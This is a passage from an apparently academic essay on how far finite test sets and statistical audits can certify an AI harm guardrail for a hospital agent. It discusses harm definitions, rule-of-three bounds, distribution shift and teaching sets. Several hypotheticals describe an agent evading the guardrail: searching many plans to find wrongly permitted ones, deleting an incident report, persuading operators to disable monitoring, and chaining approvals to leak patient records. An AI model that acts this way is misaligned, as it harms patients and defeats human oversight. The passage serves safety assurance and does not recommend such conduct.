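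The hospital could follow Bradley's advice and write H in terms of death, pain and loss of organ function. That would make the answer key easier to write, but H would no longer cover unlisted harms, and covering them was the reason for using the word "harm".

The auditors could instead pick an account of harm and derive the answers from it. But Bradley requires, among other things, that any theory of harm "fit the data", meaning people's judgements about cases, and Rabenberg accepts this requirement. Philosophers use the clear cases to test the accounts. With a little patching, several accounts fit most of the clear cases but disagree about the rest, just as several readings fit the same 400 probes. A theory of harm therefore gives little independent reason to prefer one answer in the disputed cases, which are the ones where the auditors need help.

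### Harm as a formula

Computer scientists have tried to make the definition precise enough to calculate with. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the counterfactual account but compare an action with a chosen default action, which need not be doing nothing. Leaving aside the patient's circumstances, the harm done by action a with outcome y is

$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\, \max\{0,\ U(y^*) - U(y)\}.$$

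Here ā is the default action, y* is an outcome that action might have had for the same patient, and U measures how good an outcome is for her. The "max" makes the formula count only cases where she would have done better.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, of whom half die, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. Let U be 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let the default be no treatment. The expected harm is then the probability that a patient dies under treatment and would have lived without it. For Treatment 1 this is 0, because it never kills anyone. For Treatment 2 it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because half of the patients would have lived without treatment and the treatment kills a fifth of them. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically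 prefer Treatment 1, and its lower expected harm explains why.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern compare both treatments and no treatment at once, and calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. The 16% matches the 20% of patients who die under Treatment 1 multiplied by the 80% chance that Treatment 2 would have cured them. The 20% is everyone Treatment 2 kills, including people the disease would have killed anyway. An auditor who asks "What share of patients does Treatment 1 harm?" can therefore mark either 0 or 16% as correct, depending on which paper she relies on.

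Beckers and colleagues say an event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for her than both an alternative outcome and a default level of well-being. Their notion of cause handles preemption by holding some actual facts fixed. The pump did not deliver the overdose. If you hold that fixed and remove the agent's order, the patient's liver is fine, so the order caused the damage. The default keeps a withheld benefit, such as a free fitness course, from counting as harm when nobody is entitled to expect it.

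But someone has to choose the default. Beckers and colleagues point out that a customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who counts on tips, but probably doesn't harm a European one, even though the causal structure is the same. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and regard the flexibility as an advantage. Richens and colleagues say much the same about their default action. That seems reasonable for a modelling tool, but it means auditors must settle what the patient was entitled to expect before they can use either definition.

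Even choosing a default doesn't always settle whether someone was harmed. Richens and colleagues compare two cases. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The cases have the same causal model with different labels, yet people tend to say that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter didn't. To get both verdicts, Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect of the theft but the total effect of the shot. They conclude that "Did Alice harm Bob?" has no unambiguous answer.

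The Scientist AI guardrail also makes a choice of this kind, because Δ compares releasing an output with withholding it. If H is only that a patient comes to harm, and the pump will ruin her liver anyway, H is equally probable whether or not the output is released, so Δ is 0 and the guardrail allows the overdose. Separate guardrails could clear two agents to give the same overdose if each guardrail predicts that the other agent will go ahead. The hospital's H includes the words "because of the action", which avoids this problem only if the model interprets "because" roughly as Beckers and colleagues do. If the model interprets it as "would not have happened without", the guardrail again allows the overdose.

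In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) found a different problem, which appears when there are more than two options. They imagine three ways to manage latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep the latent infection (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant TB (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) |
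| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop a less resistant form (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. Suppose a hospital changes its standard treatment whenever the new one helps at least as many patients as it harms. It would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than with no treatment. If an answer key to "Which of these two is more harmful?" follows this rule, no model with a consistent ranking can get every answer right.

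Sawant and Stensrud prefer what they call interventionist harm, which compares average scores. All three options average 3.5, and ranking by averages can never produce a cycle. However, someone has to assign a number to every outcome. The definition also counts neither Treatment 1 nor Treatment 2 as harmful, so it misses the difference that Richens and colleagues wanted to capture.

### Cases nobody foresaw

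Even if the hospital decrees an account of harm, a default and a way to score outcomes, it still won't have a complete answer key, because the decree's wording will have to cover situations that its writers never imagined.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of language *open texture*. In a 1945 essay, he asked what we would say about an animal that looks and behaves like a cat, then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Our present use of "cat" doesn't determine the answer. Waismann distinguished open texture from ordinary vagueness. People can make a vague word like "heap" more precise by agreeing that a heap has at least fifty grains, but they can't write rules in advance for possibilities they haven't thought of.

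The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to a rule against vehicles in the park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart argued that whoever made the rule did not know what cases would arise, and that their aim was also partly unformed. They had never weighed the peace of the park against the pleasure of children with electric cars, so someone has to choose between the two when the case comes up.

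A hospital agent could easily produce such a case. Suppose it uses old recordings to imitate a dead patient's voice and phones his mother, who has dementia, every evening. She no longer remembers that he died, and the calls make her happy. Did the agent harm her? Did it harm her son? The hospital didn't answer these questions when it wrote H, and the answers don't follow from the ordinary meaning of "harm" either.

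### Unknown, disputed and unsettled answers

A question about harm can lack an answer because nobody knows it, because people disagree about it, or because nothing has settled it yet. Auditors need to tell these cases apart, since "correct reading" means something different in each.

Some questions about harm have a right answer that nobody can find. A patient dies under Treatment 2, and the auditors want to know if she would have lived without it. No one can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Even a perfect trial would show only that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated ones survive, which is consistent with any rate of counterfactual harm from 0 to 20%. The 10% above depends on the further assumption that the treatment kills people regardless of whether they would have survived the disease. In such cases the correct reading and the model's error rate are both well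 defined, but the auditors can't measure the error rate. If they drop these probes, their certificate covers only situations whose answers people can discover.

In other cases people know all the facts and still disagree about whether someone was harmed. Beckers and colleagues describe an AI system that reads brain scans better than doctors do overall, but misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. Her family compares this with what a doctor would have seen. The hospital says the system was the best available policy and compares the outcome only with others possible under that policy. Both sides may agree that a doctor would have saved her.

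People often disagree in this way when they label AI outputs. Han and colleagues (2024) had three annotators judge each item in the test set for WildGuard, a model that screens chatbot conversations. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.72 on whether the chatbot had refused a request but only 0.50 on whether its reply was harmful. If half of the replies were harmful, a kappa of 0.50 would mean that two annotators agree on about 75% of them. At that rate, two annotators would disagree on about 100 of 400 hospital probes.

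Some disagreement between annotators is carelessness, which more annotators would average out. But part of it depends on who the annotators are. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan and colleagues (2023) analysed judgements of 1,340 chatbot conversations by 252 people chosen to vary in gender, age, ethnicity and country. Ethnicity and gender had strong combined effects on what people called unsafe, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Raters of every ethnicity were sensitive to the severity of the harm, especially Indigenous and South Asian raters. So the majority answer can depend on whom the auditors recruit. The conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot, and probably contain more borderline cases than a typical day of medication orders.

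When people disagree, "correct" has to mean correct according to someone, such as an ethics committee or a majority of patients. Auditors can then certify a model, but only relative to that judge. Suppose the ethics committee and a patients' council disagree about 10% of situations. A model whose answers differ from the committee's in at most 1% of situations must differ from the council's in at least 9%. The auditors should therefore state on the certificate whose answers they used.

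The calls from the dead son are different because there may be no answer yet for anyone to report. A reading, as defined earlier, covers every possible situation, but what the hospital intended by "harm" does not. Many readings extend that intention in different ways, and none is uniquely correct. An error rate over all situations is therefore undefined. The auditors could certify the model on the settled cases only, but they would need to say which cases those are and what share of the agent's actions they make up. If 3% of actions fall outside the settled cases, a certificate of 99% accuracy on the rest does not cover that 3%.

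The Scientist AI also has trouble with these cases, because it assigns probabilities only to statements that are definitely true or false. Bengio and colleagues convert sentences like "Red is the best color" into reports that somebody said them, and they limit their accuracy guarantees to claims that are definitely true or false. "The agent harmed the patient's mother" may not be such a claim. The hospital could ask for the probability that its ethics committee would judge the calls harmful. That question has a definite answer, but the hospital would be deliberately replacing harm with the committee's judgment of harm.

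### A core of catastrophic harms

A designer could reply that none of this matters much for safety. Everyone agrees that Hart's car is a vehicle, and an engineered pandemic is a harm on every account in the table. If the guardrail is meant to prevent catastrophes, the auditors can leave out fitness courses and tips and test only the undisputed cases.

Limiting the test to undisputed cases makes an answer key much easier to write, but it also removes many of the probes that would distinguish one reading of "harm" from another. "The agent shut off the oxygen to a ward and eleven patients died. Did they come to harm?" has an undisputed answer, but a model that counts only bodily injury and a model that counts only what reviewers would call harm both get it right. The useful probes are those where plausible readings give different answers, and people tend to dispute those more often. An exception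 is an overdose whose incident report the agent deleted, which is undisputedly a harm but still exposes a model that reads "harm" as recorded harm. An audit limited to undisputed cases would need many probes like that one.

New technology can also create disputes about core cases of harm. Death is as central a harm as any, and for most of history doctors had little trouble telling whether someone had died. Then ventilators made it possible to keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed counting such patients as dead, and some people still reject that view. If a hospital had adopted the rule "no patient may die" in 1930, it would have had to decide forty years later whether these patients counted as dead under the rule.

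Bengio and colleagues' example harm events are in the core by design, and some of their wording is open in the same way. One is that the system has taken actions that "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Copying its weights to an outside server clearly qualifies, and so does persuading the operators to turn off monitoring. It is less clear whether it qualifies if the hospital's agent truthfully reports that monitoring delays emergency orders by forty seconds, and the operators then decide to turn monitoring off. Another example is a concentration of resources in a single actor beyond a specified threshold. Even with the threshold specified, it is unclear whether a thousand copies of one agent, working for a thousand different owners, are a single actor.

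Such cases are probably rare among ordinary actions, so a core audit can still support a useful claim about ordinary use. They matter more if a capable agent looks for them, as it might look for gaps in the hospital's records.

Bengio and colleagues leave such decisions to the people who write H. In their 2024 paper, they did not choose between the formal definitions of harm, and their bounds require only that harm be a yes-or-no event. In the 2026 paper, they say that they do not resolve the "very difficult normative question" of whether designers have chosen well. They add that a choice of H that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem.

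They also argue that H does not need to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. This is an advantage over training a system to pursue a badly chosen goal, since a mistake in H can't give the Predictor a goal of its own. But it is less reassuring for the hospital, which relies on the guardrail. If H leaves the evening phone calls undecided, the guardrail will still allow or block them, and the hospital will not have made that choice.

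## What an error-free run of probes shows statistically

Suppose the hospital has settled whose judgement counts, and its auditors use only probes with settled answers. The argument for a finite audit is then strong. If the auditors draw their probes at random from the situations the guardrail will handle in use, an error-free run sets an upper limit on how often the guardrail misjudges those situations. This limit doesn't depend on how many possible situations there are. Pollsters rely on the same fact when they interview a thousand voters, whether the country has five million people or 300 million.

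With random sampling, the auditors also don't have to think of strange readings in advance. Suppose that in 1% of the guardrail's cases, a patient on thirteen or more medicines comes to harm. A model that reads "harm" as quarm gets all of these wrong. The chance that 3,000 random probes include none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or about one in twelve trillion, so the auditors are almost certain to catch this model. A deviant reading is likely to pass the audit only if it agrees with the answer key in nearly every case the guardrail will handle.

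### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the share of situations in use that the model misjudges, and n the number of independent probes. One random probe avoids the misjudged situations with probability 1 − p, and all n avoid them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a bound with 95% confidence, the auditors find the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

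The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Doctors use it to put an upper limit on the risk of complications that have not yet occurred in a trial. Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) extends this warning to whole categories that a sample has missed.

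One hospital won't make a million decisions a day, but a guardrail that serves hundreds of hospitals might.

| Clean probes | 95% bound on the error rate | Misjudgements in a million decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | up to about 7,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to about 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | up to about 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true number could be zero. The 95% means that if a model's error rate is above the bound, an audit of that size will find no errors less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular model's error rate is below the bound, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the audit.

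The calculation still works with one error, which raises the bound for 3,000 probes from 0.10% to about 0.16%. But if the hospital retrains the model on the failed probe and runs the same 3,000 again, the formula no longer applies.

### When the mix of cases changes

The bound holds for the mix of situations that the auditors sampled. Write Q(s) for the frequency of situation s in the audit, P(s) for its frequency in use, and e(s) for 1 if the model misjudges s and 0 if it doesn't. If no situation is more than k times as frequent in use as in the audit, then

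$$\sum_s P(s)\,e(s) \;\le\; k \sum_s Q(s)\,e(s),$$

and the bound grows from 3/n to 3k/n. Suppose patients on more than twelve medicines make up 4% of the probes, but the hospital ends up using the agent mainly on geriatric wards, where they make up 20% of cases. If nothing else becomes more than five times as frequent, k is 5. The 3,000 clean probes now allow an error rate of 0.5%, or 5,000 misjudgements in a million decisions.

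If the audit could never have sampled a situation s, Q(s) is zero and no value of k is large enough. For example, an audit based on last year's records includes no drug approved this spring. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out more generally that a clean result sets no upper limit on the harm rate in use unless some assumption links the two distributions.

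Auditors can partly correct a known mismatch. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes modelling how often each class of situation occurs in use, then re-weighting existing test results to match. The hospital could do this for its geriatric patients, but only 120 of the 3,000 probes concern them, and 120 error-free probes can show only that the error rate for that group is below 2.5%.

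Mismatches of this kind seem to be common. Kaur compared the prompts in two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. On a scale based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. The gap is unsurprising because the designers wanted to imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check whether the designers succeeded.

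The mix of cases can also depend on the system under test. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a simulated decision-making system whose choices determined which states it visited. In 17 of 72 combinations of component and demand level, the system produced too little data to assess, so they recorded an abstention instead of a pass. They found no false alarms among the 20 components they could assess, and reported an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. The hospital has a similar problem, because an agent whose late-night discharges are blocked will start to propose something else, and the mix of cases will shift.

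### Probes that resemble one another

Auditors usually build a set of 3,000 probes from far fewer scenarios. They might write 120 and vary the names, drugs and wording of each to get 25 versions. A model that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others correctly, so each later version adds less evidence than an unrelated probe would.

A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of probes in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 probes are worth about 880 independent ones and the bound rises to 0.34%. With ρ = 1, they are worth 120 and the bound is 2.5%. Kaur recommends this only as a rough guide. The auditors can't estimate ρ from a clean run, which has no errors to correlate, so they must get it from another source.

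Repeated answers to the same question raise a similar issue. Kaur cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and about half of the responses to one of the four were bad. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that can produce a bad response, but not the share of responses that are bad, which is what users would experience.

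Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a guardrail could answer a probe correctly a thousand times and then get it wrong. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure such rare failures with fewer samples. The method steers the model so that harmful outputs become more common, then gives each one less weight to correct for the steering. It also uses extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, to predict the worst cases among untried queries. This can provide more information from a small sample than the rule of three can, but the prediction still requires the untried queries to resemble the tried ones.

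### Rare harms and severe ones

An error rate counts every misjudgement equally, whether the guardrail delays a harmless blood test or allows a fatal overdose. Suppose one in a thousand of the agent's actions is harmful. A guardrail that answers "no harm" to everything has an error rate of 0.1% and a 5% chance of passing an audit of 3,000 random probes. The 0.1% bound from an error-free audit of that size is therefore compatible with a guardrail that never blocks anything.

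The hospital can get a much tighter bound by sampling harmful actions separately. If the model recognises all of 3,000 randomly chosen harmful actions, it misses at most 0.1% of harmful actions, with 95% confidence. Because only one action in a thousand is harmful, the missed harms make up at most one in a million of all actions. A plain random sample would need three million probes to establish the same bound.

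A random sample of harmful actions is hard to get. The incident database contains only recorded harms, so a model that classifies only recorded harms as harmful would pass a test drawn from it. Even in a good sample, every harm counts equally, however severe. If one harmful action in 10,000 would kill everyone on a hospital ward, 3,000 harmful probes would probably include no such action.

### An agent that searches for permitted actions

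The bound also assumes that the actions the guardrail faces are like random draws. An agent under pressure to free up beds instead compares many plans and keeps the best one that the guardrail permits.

Suppose the guardrail wrongly permits one plan in 10,000, and the agent searches through 100,000. It will come across about ten wrongly permitted plans, and the chance that it finds none is less than one in 20,000. Some of those ten will probably free up a lot of beds by sending sick people home early, which the guardrail normally forbids. If one of them is the best permitted plan, the agent carries it out. This can happen even if the agent has no hostile intent and doesn't know that the guardrail has made a mistake.

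In the formula, k is close to 10,000, because misjudged plans are one in 10,000 of the probes but could be nearly all of the actions carried out. With 3,000 clean probes, 3k/n is then about 10, or 1,000%, and an upper bound above 100% rules nothing out. To keep the chance of meeting any misjudged plan in such a search below 1%, the hospital needs an error rate below one in ten million. Showing that would take 30 million clean probes, and they would have to resemble the plans the agent considers.

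### What engineers learned from testing software

Engineers faced these limits long before AI guardrails existed. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years, so testers could try only a tiny sample, which might leave out whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...", and recommended looking at a program's structure instead.

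Dijkstra is right that testing can't show the absence of errors, but a random sample can support the weaker claim that the error rate is low. He wanted more than a low rate because nobody knows in advance which multiplications a user will need. The hospital might accept a low rate of needless delays, but for fatal orders it would want something closer to Dijkstra's standard.

Testing can take too long to establish even a failure rate if that rate must be very low. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, showed this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure. Fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating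 from the improvement doesn't help enough either, because finding the last relevant bug would still take tens of thousands of years or more.

They found one exception, a slow system that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A guardrail is somewhat similar because the hospital can probe thousands of copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing had made very large test runs feasible in general, and that the limit then becomes how far the test equipment and the answer key can be trusted.

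The hospital would reach that limit early. If a clinician needs two minutes to work out the intended answer to a probe, three million answers take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work. If clinicians get one answer in a thousand wrong, even a perfect model will disagree with the answer key about 3,000 times. An error-free run of three million would then be a sign that something had gone wrong, perhaps that the model had learned the clinicians' mistakes.

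### What prior beliefs add

If testing alone can't support a strong claim, people may hope to combine it with other reasons for confidence. Bayesian statistics lets them do so, by starting from a prior probability for each possible failure rate. In their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, first considered an observer who starts from almost complete ignorance. After a system has run for a time t₀ without failure, this observer's probability that it will run for a further time t is

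$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run without error has an even chance of doing so for as long again. A hospital guardrail with 3,000 error-free probes has an even chance of getting its next 3,000 decisions right, but only about a 0.3% chance of getting the next million right.

A more optimistic prior gives better figures, but the improvement comes mostly from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini found that someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe that figure before testing starts.

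*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a more cautious method that leads to the same conclusion. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate with the most pessimistic prior consistent with those beliefs. Suppose the hospital is 90% sure before testing that its guardrail errs at most once in a million decisions. After 3,000 clean probes, it can be at least 99.4% sure that the error rate is no more than one in 1,000. But its guaranteed confidence that the rate is no more than one in 100,000 rises only from 90% to 90.2%. A run of n clean tests is informative about error rates of around 1/n and above, but provides little information about much smaller ones.

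Small doubts also matter more than people expect. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who has a doubt x that a system's failure probability is below y. The chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as x + y − xy. If the expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below one in 100,000, then x = 0.01 and y = 0.00001, which gives about 1%, nearly all of it from the doubt.

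Bishop and colleagues describe an example from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose software protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) says that showing this with 99% confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence for the Sizewell B system was good enough. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could be relied on for more of the protection. Extensive testing later supported this weaker figure.

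A prior for an AI guardrail would have to come from something like LawZero's semantic anchoring argument. Even a 1% chance that the argument is wrong would be too high to support any claim of a one-in-a-million error rate.

### Why situations have no coverage measure

Software testers also measure how much of a program their tests cover. They can count the lines that ran, or check that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Aviation authorities require the second check for the most critical software. A program's text provides a finite list of things to cover, and a line that no test has run is an obvious place to look for bugs. These measures show where testing has been thin, but they don't give a probability of failure.

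Code coverage means little for a neural network. A typical network performs much the same additions and multiplications on every input, so a single probe can run nearly all of its code. Auditors would like to cover situations instead, but nobody has a list of those. If they described each situation by twenty yes-or-no features, they could report what share of the 1,048,576 combinations they had tested. But if none of the features is the number of medicines, an audit with 100% coverage can still miss quarm.

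For a measure to be useful, the model would also need to treat nearby situations similarly, so that one probe could represent those around it. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software often lacks this continuity, and language models seem to lack it too. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small formatting changes that preserved meaning switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. Newer models may be more consistent, but auditors would have to show this for the specific model they are testing.

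Weighting situations by how often they occur in use gives a sensible measure of how much an audit has left unchecked, because rare situations then count for little. But these weights are the deployment distribution, which gives almost no weight to the rare case that an agent will find by searching.

### The smallest harm rate a clean result can speak to

Several papers from 2026 apply this old statistics to AI. Kaur asks how far a clean result should move someone who is deciding between two hypotheses, that a model's harm rate is p or that it is only half of p. A clean run of n trials multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

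$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n \approx e^{-np/2}.$$

Suppose evaluators can run at most N trials and want an error-free run to at least halve those odds. Then p must be at least 2 ln 2/N, or about 1.4/N. For 100,000 trials, that is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Kaur proved that at any lower rate, no evaluation with that many trials or fewer can halve the odds through an error-free run, however varied its prompts. For a guardrail making a million decisions a day, a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ means 14 harms a day.

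The theorem is less dramatic than it sounds. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, and the result is close to the rule of three in reverse. A clean run of 100,000 trials still bounds the harm rate at about 0.003%, but evaluators can't use it to argue that the rate is one in a million rather than two in a million. Evaluators also choose how many trials to run, and with a reliable automatic marker they could run far more.

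Kaur's results are more encouraging for common failures. If a model causes harm in 1% of trials, 299 trials are enough to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. If the rate is 0.1%, the model has a 59% chance of completing a 520-prompt benchmark with no failures. Developers seldom publish the numbers needed for these calculations. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

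The theorem assumes that trials are roughly independent, and Kaur points out that skilled testers who adapt their questions can learn much more from fewer attempts. Suppose a team finds a fault in 90% of the models that misread "harm" and wrongly reports one in 10% of the models that don't. If the team reports no fault in a model, the odds that the model misreads "harm" fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to reduce the odds that a model's harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by the same factor.

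These percentages are invented for illustration, and the hospital would have to measure its own. It could deliberately train some models to misread "harm" and see how often the team notices. This works only if accidental misreadings are about as easy to find as planted ones and the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the team asks a hundred questions.

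### Certificates for regulators

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want regulators to require statistical certificates. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability δ and the range of inputs the certificate should cover. Testers would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate over that range, and the system would pass if the bound was no higher than δ. This separates the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical question of how much risk there is.

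To calculate the bound, testers take an input that the system classifies correctly and generate many slightly altered versions. For each version, they record the highest score the system gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the testers can estimate how often a wrong answer would score highest, even if none did in the sample. They then average these estimates over many inputs and add a margin for sampling error.

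The method can go below 3/n for a single input only because it assumes a normal distribution. Levy and Perl report that this assumption often fails for language models when the alterations are typing errors, and that the formal guarantee is then lost. They add that the estimates can still be accurate, and cite a case in which the method gave 94.44% and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. But the failure rate in that case was above 5%, so the comparison is little evidence that the method is accurate for failure rates of one in a million.

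The paper lists further limits. Sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range, and it becomes void if conditions of use change materially. The paper's worked example, an automatic braking system for cars, borrows the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour but includes no measured failure rate. The sampling margin would be a serious obstacle because the paper calculates it with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ inputs to shrink the margin to 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence.

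The scheme fits a braking system better than it fits the word "harm", because an authority can describe the range of glare and scratches on a lens. For the hospital, the method could certify that the guardrail gives the same answer when someone rewords a probe about an overdose, but not that it will judge a new kind of situation correctly.

### Harms that take several steps

Small risks can build up over a long interaction. If each turn of a conversation is safe with a probability of at least 99.9%, the guarantee that all 100 turns are safe is only about 90%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve this guarantee by using the structure of conversations. Some harms, though, occur only if an agent gets several things past its guardrail. The probabilities of these steps multiply, which lowers the hospital's risk.

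*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that split a dangerous task into steps and start an agent from a prepared state at each one. It reanalyses a published evaluation in which two older Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four steps. It uses those forty failures to calculate, with 97.5% confidence, how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%.

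The record covers up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof, if the agent has to start over after a failed attempt, but only 10 if it keeps the steps it has already completed. With a small success probability p at each of four steps and B attempts, the chance of completion is roughly Bp⁴ if the agent starts over and (Bp)⁴/24 if it keeps its progress, which grows much faster with B. A hospital could make an agent start over by cancelling its earlier approvals whenever the guardrail blocks one of its orders.

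The calculation assumes that the agent's chance of success at each step is never higher in use than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say that the audit doesn't test it. The assumption fails if, for instance, the agent learns from its attempts. The calculation also assumes that there is no other route to the goal.

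It also fails if the attempts share a hidden cause. In their example, every attempt succeeds if some hidden condition holds, which has probability r, and fails otherwise. Each step then succeeds with probability r when tested afresh, but two steps in a row also succeed with probability r, not r². A misreading of "harm" is a hidden condition of this kind, as with the guardrail on the mental-health chatbot. The agent might need four approvals to leak patient records, each of which the guardrail has a 9% chance of wrongly granting. The guardrail would grant all four less than 0.01% of the time if its errors were independent, but 9% of the time if they all came from one misreading.

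## When a finite test set is complete

Random probes can show that a guardrail seldom misjudges a case, but they can miss rare errors that an agent searching for permitted plans may find. Some finite tests, by contrast, prove that a system answers every possible question correctly, including infinitely many outside the test. The proof relies on something the testers already know about the system, and it fails if they are wrong.

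### Thresholds and exceptions

Suppose the hospital counts more than 4,000 mg of paracetamol in a day as an overdose. The auditors know that the model also uses a single cut-off, but they don't know whether it is the right one. Doses come in whole milligrams from 0 to 10,000. If the model answers "no overdose" at 4,000 mg and "overdose" at 4,001 mg, its cut-off must lie between the two, so the model is also right about the other 9,999 doses.

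Computer scientists call a set of labelled examples a teaching set if only one concept in a given family fits all of them. They usually study how a teacher can train a learner with few examples, but auditors can use the same set to check a finished model. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares ways to locate a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1 to within 0.001. A learner that receives random examples needs about 1,000. One that picks its own questions, halving the remaining range each time, needs about ten. A teacher who already knows the cut-off, as an auditor with an answer key does, needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above, whatever precision is required.

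Now suppose the model has the right cut-off but may get one dose wrong, which could be any dose. The auditors then have to test all 10,001 doses, because any dose they skip could be the exception. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) gives the general form of this argument. If a concept might apply to exactly one of m points or to none, m − 1 negative answers don't settle whether it applies to the last point. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) points out that if the model could give any pattern of answers, only a test of every input identifies it. For situations described by twenty yes-or-no features, that means testing all 1,048,576 combinations.

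If auditors can list every way the model might understand harm, they need at most one question to rule out each wrong interpretation. With ten possible interpretations, nine well-chosen questions are enough. But someone has to be able to grade those questions, and nobody can grade the ones that would distinguish actual harm from what people would eventually judge to be harm.

A family of concepts can also have a low VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, and still have no finite teaching sets. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family's concepts can label in every possible way. When it is low, a learner can reach a low error rate from a modest number of random examples. Yet *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes an infinite family with a VC dimension of 1 in which no concept has a finite teaching set. So even if harm is easy to learn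 approximately, a complete finite test for it might not exist.

### Machines with a known number of states

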